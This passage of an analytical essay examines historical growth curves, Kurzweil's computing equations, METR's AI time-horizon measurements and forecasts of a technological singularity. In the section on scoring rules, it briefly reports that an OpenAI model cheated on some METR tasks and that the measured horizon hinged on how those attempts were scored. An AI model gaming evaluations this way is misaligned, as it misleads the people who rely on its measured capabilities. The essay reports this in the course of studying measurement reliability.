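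The model fits recent growth worst, and recent growth matters most for the forecast. Without shocks, a curve with a *B* of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, much faster than the world economy was. The model also fits the industrial revolution poorly. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman reported that a version fitted to the data up to 1700 gave only about a one in ten chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

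Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. He does not expect infinite output, which physics forbids. In his equations, steady growth almost never happens if every input to production depends on output. Economists usually produce steady growth in their models by assuming that something, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate. But a model in which growth naturally accelerates still has to explain why income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

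### Guesses about the ancient world

Both sides rely on figures that may be too poor to settle the question. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola.

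What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) lists three ways to estimate ancient populations: genetic evidence, archaeological evidence and educated guesses. Authors copy and adjust one another's figures, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman cites a database that puts the uncertainty in population estimates at 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

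Errors of this size can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Kremer's main series has 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. With four million in 10,000 BC, average growth rises from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent afterwards. The demographer John Durand's mid-range figures, which Kremer prints in an appendix, are 300 million and 510 million. With Durand's figures and the same starting population, growth falls from 0.043 per cent to 0.035 per cent.

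Garfinkel tested the data from before 1700 and could not reject constant exponential growth. A regression on the full series can't distinguish gradual acceleration from a sudden jump in the growth rate, because both produce a positive correlation between population and growth rate. If population had been constant until 1700 and then grown by 2 per cent a year, the regression would still find faster growth at higher populations.

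The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Garfinkel's doubts remove evidence for both sides, because the slow growth between AD 1 and 1500, one of the main arguments for separate jumps, comes from the same unreliable figures. Christiano also argued that a smooth acceleration with random shocks needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials, and that it fits the better data since 1500. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, while any value above 0 leads to a singularity.

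Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that separate periods are plausible. For example, foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital, while farmers can clear land and breed animals. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on historians' accounts of the periods, not on the population figures.

### How assumptions become data

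A researcher can find a curve in historical estimates because someone used that curve to produce them. Suppose a demographer has evidence about population in only two years, 10,000 BC and AD 1, and fills in nine dates between them from a hyperbola. Someone else then fits a hyperbola to all eleven points as if each were an observation and gets an R² of 1, even though nine of the points add no information about the past.

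Kremer's table may contain an assumption of this kind, though it favours a different curve. It gives 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC. Population nearly doubles every thousand years, so the figures seem more likely to come from a rule of thumb than from measurements. Kremer recognized this problem, but argued that filling gaps with steady exponential growth would make a hyperbola harder to find. That is true, but the same possibility weakens Garfinkel's finding that the early data look exponential.

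Output estimates carry a larger risk, because most of them start from population figures. DeLong found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, income per person was higher when population grew faster, and he used this relationship to calculate incomes for earlier periods. Output is population multiplied by income per person, so any acceleration in the population figures raises his output figures twice, once directly and once through income. The method did poorly when Roodman compared it with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. It showed income per person rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

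Roodman filled the gaps in his own series before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, the series shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

Some figures may be mistakes. For the population between one million and 500,000 BC, Hanson used an estimate of half a million people from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's population density by its land area and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who assumed that the paper contained an error.

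### Milestones and population

Korotayev's curve for milestones and von Foerster's curve for population both end within a few years of 2027. Korotayev and the Russian researcher Fomin therefore argue that milestones arrive at a rate proportional to the number of people alive.

Mathematically, this only restates the two fits, because any two hyperbolas with the same singularity date stay in proportion, whatever they describe. If each gap covers half of the time remaining until that date, von Foerster's equation gives about 124 billion person-years for every gap, where a person-year is one person living for one year.

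One can test the claim by replacing the fitted population curve with actual estimates. The table does this for gaps between Modis's milestones, mostly using Kremer's figures. The last gap ends at the artificial intelligence milestone on Modis's newest list.

| Gap between milestones | Years | Person-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 9000–2900 BC | 6,093 | 36 |
| 440 BC–AD 560 | 1,000 | 170 |
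| 1461–1775 | 314 | 175 |
| 1775–1900 | 125 | 140 |
| 1900–1950 | 50 | 100 |
| 1950–1995 | 45 | 180 |
| 1995–2023 | 28 | 190 |

From 440 BC on, the gaps shrink from 1,000 years to 28, but the person-years in each gap stay within a factor of two. This supports the link for recorded history and agrees with the roughly constant rate per person that the Deep Freeze 9 blogger found. The gap after the start of farming has far too few person-years to fit this pattern, although the population figures for that time are the weakest.

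Selection could produce the same pattern, because a compiler who spaces events at halving intervals will get roughly equal numbers of person-years between them whenever population follows a hyperbola. The two explanations give different predictions once population leaves that curve, as it has since the 1990s. Korotayev's equation would have put the milestone after 1995 in about 2012, not 2023. With 8.3 billion people, the link between milestones and person-years implies a milestone every 15 to 20 years, and no singularity unless population growth starts to accelerate again. One recent milestone, chosen by one compiler, is too little evidence to decide between the explanations.

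### Could AI restore the feedback?

Kremer's feedback depends on higher output leading to more people, which no longer happens in rich countries. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of "just a little above two children" to keep the population steady. Kremer's fuller model also predicts a slowdown, because incomes eventually rise above subsistence and richer parents have fewer children.

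In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this change explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1880. While higher output supported more people, the number of potential inventors could grow faster and faster. This feedback ended once births fell. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population.

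Machines that could do all human work, including research, would bring the feedback back, because people can build more of them with the extra output. In the simplest case, let *L* be the number of workers, almost all of them machines, and let output be *AL*. If a fixed share *s* of output goes into building machines that don't wear out, then

d*L*/d*t* = *sAL*

so the workforce grows at the rate *sA*. Better technology makes the workforce grow faster, and a larger workforce improves technology. Both then head for infinity at a finite date, even if each new idea is harder to find than the last. No such equation could hold for long with human workers, since people can have only so many children and need years to grow up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes a similar point, that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility unless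 machine intelligence can replace human labour.

The argument depends heavily on the word "all". If some essential tasks still need people, the number of people limits output, however many machines there are. Energy, raw materials or the time experiments take could also limit it. Population history can't show how soon any of these limits would matter, because every inventor so far has been a human who had to be born and brought up.

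## Computing power and AI capability

Kurzweil claimed double-exponential growth for a measured quantity, computing speed per dollar. Its growth accelerated during the twentieth century, but the change looks more like an abrupt one around the Second World War than a gradual one, and doublings have taken longer since about 2005. The strongest current evidence of acceleration comes from AI. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown at least exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024, but there are too few recent measurements to show which curve it follows.

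### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's series curves upwards on a lin-log plot because its doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one. He stressed that no single invention was responsible. Electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each took over when the previous technology reached its limits. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he added that magnetic storage, which relies on different physics, had also doubled every year.

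He derives the curve in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. It has two main quantities: *V*, the speed of computation per unit of cost, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers help people gain knowledge:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that these also grow exponentially:

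*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), which itself rises exponentially. Knowledge and computing speed therefore both grow double-exponentially.

The second level of growth comes entirely from the assumption about resources. Kurzweil describes the growth in resources as feedback, in which better price-performance attracts more investment. But in his equation *N* depends only on the date, not on how good computers are. If resources grew in proportion to computing speed, the result would be a hyperbola, as the table shows.

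| Assumption | Equation for knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resources stay constant | d*W*/d*t* proportional to *W* | Exponential growth |
| Resources grow exponentially with time | d*W*/d*t* proportional to e^(*c*₄*t*)*W* | Double-exponential growth |
| Resources grow in proportion to computing speed | d*W*/d*t* proportional to *W*² | Hyperbolic growth |
| Resources stay constant and new knowledge gets harder to find | d*W*/d*t* proportional to √*W*, for example | *W* eventually grows as *t*², slower than exponentially |

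Kurzweil rejects the hyperbolic equation because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. He also calls *V* = *c*₁*W* a conservative assumption, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. But when he lets knowledge grow at a rate exponential in *W*, the solution again becomes infinite at a finite date. The double exponential therefore depends on assuming weaker feedback than he thinks there is.

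Some independent evidence weighed against the first equation. The computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that a century of exponential growth in information technology seemed to be accelerating, but he also noted that the field's scientific literature doubled only every five years, while the hardware doubled every 18 months. If the literature is a fair measure of knowledge, computing speed was not proportional to knowledge.

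Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data:

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The next table lists values of *S* and the doubling times calculated from the slope of the curve.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
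| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | About 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | About 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that all human brains together perform 10²⁶. Under the formula, computing power equal to one brain would therefore cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and computing power equal to all human brains would cost $1,000 around 2049.

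The growth rate in this formula rises slowly, by a factor of 3.4 in a century. It therefore doubles about every 57 years, whereas Kurzweil has the rate of paradigm shifts doubling every decade. This slow rise also conflicts with his derivation, in which the growth rate rises exactly as fast as resources do. He put those resources at about a trillion dollars a year around 2005. Dividing by 3.4 gives nearly 300 billion dollars a year around 1905, when the computing industry consisted of little more than mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Resources must have grown by much more than a factor of 3.4 over that century, so each extra dollar must have bought less and less progress, which the equations do not allow for.

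### Computing before and after 2005

Two independent studies confirm that progress in computing sped up. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, which is 41 to 46 doublings. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. If nearly all the doublings came in the six decades after it, they took an average of about a year and a half or less each.

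In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they rejected exponential growth at a constant rate but could not reject super-exponential growth, in which doubling times shrink.

This result supports Kurzweil's view that information technology has not always grown at one steady rate. It does not establish that growth accelerated smoothly, because a single break would also rule out a constant exponential. Suppose that computing speed per dollar had doubled every ten years until 1945 and every 18 months afterwards. A double-exponential curve would fit the points fairly closely and would predict ever faster doublings after 2000, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Kurzweil's three doubling times also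 roughly match changes in technology, since the last period, from 1966, is the age of integrated circuits.

The years after 2005 are a better test, because Kurzweil had already published his formula. Around then, chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds as they had before without overheating the chips. They turned to chips that do many calculations at once, including graphics processors (GPUs), which now run most AI. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compared 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and about every two years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used.

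A doubling time of two and a half years gives a 64-fold improvement over those fifteen years, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000-fold. The comparison covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the extra gain from moving to them from ordinary processors, but that gain is not nearly enough to make up the difference. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a GPU released in 2022 for about $1,600 (a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars), performs about 83 trillion calculations per second at ordinary precision, less than a hundredth of what the formula predicted for 2023. Less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for much AI work, narrows the gap but does not close it.

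So the upward curve did not continue. Price-performance kept growing exponentially, but at about the pace of the mid-twentieth century or slower. Companies made up for this by buying far more chips. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Money, the *N* in Kurzweil's equations, had become a major source of this growth, though it bought more chips instead of making price-performance improve faster.

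### How METR measures AI

Computing power is only an input to AI capability, which is usually measured by tests with a maximum score of 100 per cent. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, introduced a measure with no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

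To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*.

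The horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between an hour and a half and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for several leading models.

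| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and increased their number from 170 to 228. With the new set of tasks, the estimated doubling time depended heavily on the period measured.

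| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which follows METR's data to October 2026, estimates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 104 to 158.

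Unlike the milestone line, these figures are plotted against ordinary calendar time, so the axes cannot create the acceleration. Most of the tasks also existed before the models that attempted them, so each new model was a test of a trend that METR had already published. The horizon matched or exceeded that trend.

### A straight line, a break or a bend

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve, which is a straight line on its lin-log plot, fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The R² was 0.98, but as with the milestones, a high R² over a long range does not rule out other curves.

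*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proposes instead that growth was already slowing. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fair. They fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, the few newest models dominate the fit.

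Within months, later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which in this case fell in spring or summer 2025. The leading models of that period had horizons of about 1.5 to 2.25 hours, so the ceiling would have been somewhere between three and five hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

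Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other's effects: the basic language model and "reasoning", which companies produce by training a model to work through a problem before it answers. Each follows a logistic curve. As the first levels off, the second rises, so their product keeps growing almost exponentially for a while. This is Kurzweil's succession of paradigms without his assumption that another will always arrive. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

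Most of the other evidence points to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: METR's horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a much stricter test than calculating R² on the complete data.

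Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it, rather than a smooth curve. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For METR's time horizon, this means faster exponential growth after a break in 2024. Several super-exponential curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

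A plausible cause of a break is that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses so much of the total computing power that it can no longer grow faster than the total.

In Lee's figures, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the newest points. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be almost five months at 5 hours and about two months at 66. Even the low figure suggests that growth had sped up, but the increase could be anywhere from modest to very large.

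### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The best-known super-exponential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version of the model behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, like the gaps between Panov's revolutions, so they add up to ten times the first. If the first doubling takes 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years.

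An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because an AI with finite abilities would have one if it could complete at least half of the tasks of any given length. The forecasters also argued that longer tasks may need fewer and fewer new skills. For example, someone who can manage a month-long project has already learned most of what a two-month project requires. These are reasons to expect doublings to get easier at some point, but they do not show when this starts or that the figure is 10 per cent.

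The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the model's shrinking doubling times had little justification and matched METR's earlier data poorly, and that the starting horizon hardly affected the result. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, the AI would need ten more doublings to reach any given length, but the curve would still become infinite on the same date, because that date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent by which each doubling time shrinks.

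The next table compares this curve with a plain exponential. Both start from 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of 131 days.

| Time after February 2026 | Exponential | Each doubling 10% faster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83 hours | 103 hours | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 217 hours | 422 hours | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 571 hours | 2,550 hours | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 3,940 hours | 1.7 million hours | 440 |
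| 3.6 years | 12,300 hours | Infinite | – |

After a year, the curves differ by about a quarter. In a January note, METR (2026) put its usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. The curves therefore take about 18 months to differ by as much as the error in a single measurement. By then both curves are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached this limit in spring 2026, and in May it was the last model on METR's plot.

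Fitting the individual test results instead of the horizons does not solve the problem. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried four curves and found that they fitted the data equally well. The table gives the average date at which three of the curves reach each of two horizons, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
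|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic (super-exponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law (super-exponential here) | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length. Moss also tried a curve with a singularity date. The statistical method starts from an assumed range of dates and narrows it as far as the data allow. Here the range barely changed, so the estimated date came mostly from the initial assumption.

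Todd made a similar point about single models when Mythos appeared. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he estimated from other benchmarks that the model's time horizon might be around 40 hours, longer than any of METR's tasks. But the jump could be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, and one data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend.

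### Choosing tasks instead of milestones

METR's curve depends on which tasks are included, just as Modis's depends on which milestones are in his list. After the January 2026 revision added new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower early points and higher late ones made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it described as a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

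The longest tasks matter most for the newest models but are the hardest to measure. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most in 2025. One or two extra successes in that range could raise a model's horizon significantly, and a company could get them by training on similar problems.

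Modis assumed that all milestones were equally important. Similarly, a reader of METR's plot might assume that every doubling of task length is an equal step forward. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

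Their study also gives good support to METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After they adjusted the scale, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes therefore does not fully explain the steady rise. However, they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than the current ones.

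Scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Less than five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so depending on the rule, there was either no progress or a doubling about every month.

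The most serious form of selection is that all the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace professional workers, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is an arbitrary and undemanding standard. These objections limit what a 12-hour horizon means, but they are less damaging to the trend, because the horizon at 80 per cent success, though much shorter, has grown at a similar rate.

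Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the trend more directly, using data on how OpenAI's staff used AI for their own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's line would predict. The data cover only four months at one company. But companies train AI mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check, so we would expect the fastest progress on the kind of task found in benchmarks.

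### Acceleration in 2026

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

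This answers Marcus's argument in May that Mythos was not far above the trend on a broader index. METR used Anthropic's own version of that index, and the result depended on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. When a few unreleased models are included, the data show a steeper line instead. AI's contribution to research is then also several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the length of real tasks is behind it in Naam's data.

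METR estimated the speed-up at about twofold, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the estimate uses progress between 2023 and 2025 as its baseline, which may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

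Another difficulty is that the index's points have no natural unit, whereas a time horizon is at least measured in hours. Rescaling the upper end of the index could create or remove an apparent acceleration without changing the order of the models. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points a year, which is a useful comparison only if a point near the top represents as much progress as one near the bottom.

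Even so, the finding matters for Kurzweil's argument because it is direct evidence that better machines are speeding up the development of their successors. So far they do this mainly by assisting human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. One year at about twice the old speed could mean that the pace rose once, from one steady rate to another, as it did with reasoning models, or that each improvement in AI raises the pace further. The second would be super-exponential growth, driven by the feedback that Kurzweil described in words but left out of his equation for resources.

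## Extending the line to a date

Kurzweil called his chart a countdown, but he also insists that nobody can validly extend its line. Others have extended this line or similar series, some long before Kurzweil, and reached dates from 1921 to 2053.

### A paradigm shift every week

In September 2005, Kevin Drum complained in Washington Monthly that the chart "cheats" because it stops about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart, which would make the Singularity imminent rather than 40 years away. Drum raised this objection even though he already believed that computers would match the human brain in about 20 years.

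The one-week gap depends on where Drum stopped. On a line of slope 1, the gap is always the same fraction of the time before present. Drum stopped a month before the present and got a week, which is about a quarter. If he had stopped a year before the present, the gap would have been three months, and if he had stopped a day before, it would have been six hours.

Even so, the extension is a fair test of one version of the law, in which each gap takes up half of the time left before the singularity. If the singularity were due in 2005, eight or nine milestones should have occurred between 1975 and August 2005, most of them in the last few years. Kurzweil's chart has two, the personal computer and the Web, so the line can't have been heading for a singularity in 2005. A line heading for 2029 passes the test easily, because it implies a gap of about 12 years in 2005.

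Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot "cannot go into the future". He is right about the graph, since a logarithmic axis of years before the present never reaches the present. But the law behind the line does not have this limit. Anyone who replaces "years before the present" with "years before *t*\*" can calculate when the next milestone is due, as Korotayev later did.

When Kevin Kelly repeated Drum's argument in 2006, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He would extend only a straight line on a lin-log plot, and only after checking that the technology will not reach a limit first. He pointed to another chart in his book, which shows how long inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. That chart has an ordinary time axis, so it can be extended to future dates, but it covers only a few communication technologies over roughly a century.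 The milestones from the past four billion years do not form a straight line on such axes, so by Kurzweil's own rule they show only that change has sped up in the past and cannot support a forecast.

Kelly went further than Drum. In The Technium he wrote that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at time zero, which is always now. This is too strong, because if a milestone had occurred every hundred years, the line would be horizontal and the gap between milestones would still be a hundred years at the present. The gap shrinks to zero only if the line slopes and whoever compiled the milestones measures time from the present.

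Kelly thought that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800 (he died in 1790), he would have found a singularity in that year. The canonical milestones do not support this. The gap between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution takes up 314 of the 339 years from the Renaissance to 1800, or 93 per cent. Each earlier gap takes up between 34 and 75 per cent of the time from its start to 1800, so the line would have bent. A least-squares fit of a simple hyperbola to the milestones up to 1775 gives a singularity date of about 2080, with a 95 per cent range from the 1870s to the 2370s.

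But Franklin would not have had this list. A compiler in 1800 would probably have included recent events that later compilers dropped, and those events would have moved the date closer to 1800. Kelly describes the singularity as a mirage that moves along with us, and he may be right, but the cause would then be how people choose events, not the logarithmic axes.

### The dates people have reached

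A list of milestones yields a date once *t*\* replaces the present. Korotayev reviews several earlier attempts. The earliest he knows of is by the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 put the singularity in 1981. Panov's series converged in 2004. After the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, it implied further revolutions in about 1999, 2002 and 2003, and infinitely many by 2004.

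Korotayev also corrects a claim by Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of world history, that Panov, Kurzweil and the economist Graeme Snooks had independently extended the curve to the middle of the 21st century. Panov's date was 2004, and Kurzweil and Snooks had not calculated a date from the curve.

Schmidhuber expected history to converge around 2040. From his computing series, he also expected a radical change by 2015, a quarter of a century after the Web, because the Web had come half a century after the first program-controlled computers. His list of turning points in human history put the next one at 2020 and, if the intervals keep halving, the following ones at 2030 and 2035. He did not say what would count as a radical change or turning point, so a supporter could cite deep learning for 2015 and ChatGPT for 2020. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off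 around 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Author | Published | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Essay dated 1909 | 1921 |
| Hawkins | 1983 | 2053 |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Modis, exponential curve | 2002 | 2020 or 2025 |
| Panov | 2005 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | About 2040 |
| Korotayev, canonical milestones | 2018 | 2029 |
| Korotayev, Panov's list | 2018 | 2027 |

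Modis gives two dates because his series of shrinking gaps adds up to about 25 years, which he counted from 2000 in his first article and from 1995 in later ones. He never expected this singularity to happen.

The canonical milestones are not enough to determine which of these dates is best. If the exponent of the hyperbola is fixed at 1, the 95 per cent range for *t*\* runs from about 2004 to 2058. Rounded to the nearest year, every twenty-first-century date in the table lies within that range.

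### Modis's two forecasts

The most specific forecasts are those Modis made in 2002. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to complexity per milestone, then converted the complexity of each future milestone back into a gap in years. The confidence level for each curve, 30 per cent for the exponential and 70 per cent for the logistic, is the chance of getting a fit at least as poor as the one observed if that curve were true. These levels are not the odds that each curve is right, although they happen to add up to 100, and neither is low enough to rule a curve out.

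The exponential and logistic curves differ mainly in the gap they predict after the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, which is 29 years for the exponential and 42 for the logistic. The gap on Modis's list is 45 years, because his next milestone is the Internet. If he had counted the personal computer as a milestone, as Kurzweil did, the gap would have been close to 29 years, and much of the case for the logistic would have disappeared.

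The table gives the forecasts as *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* lists them.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
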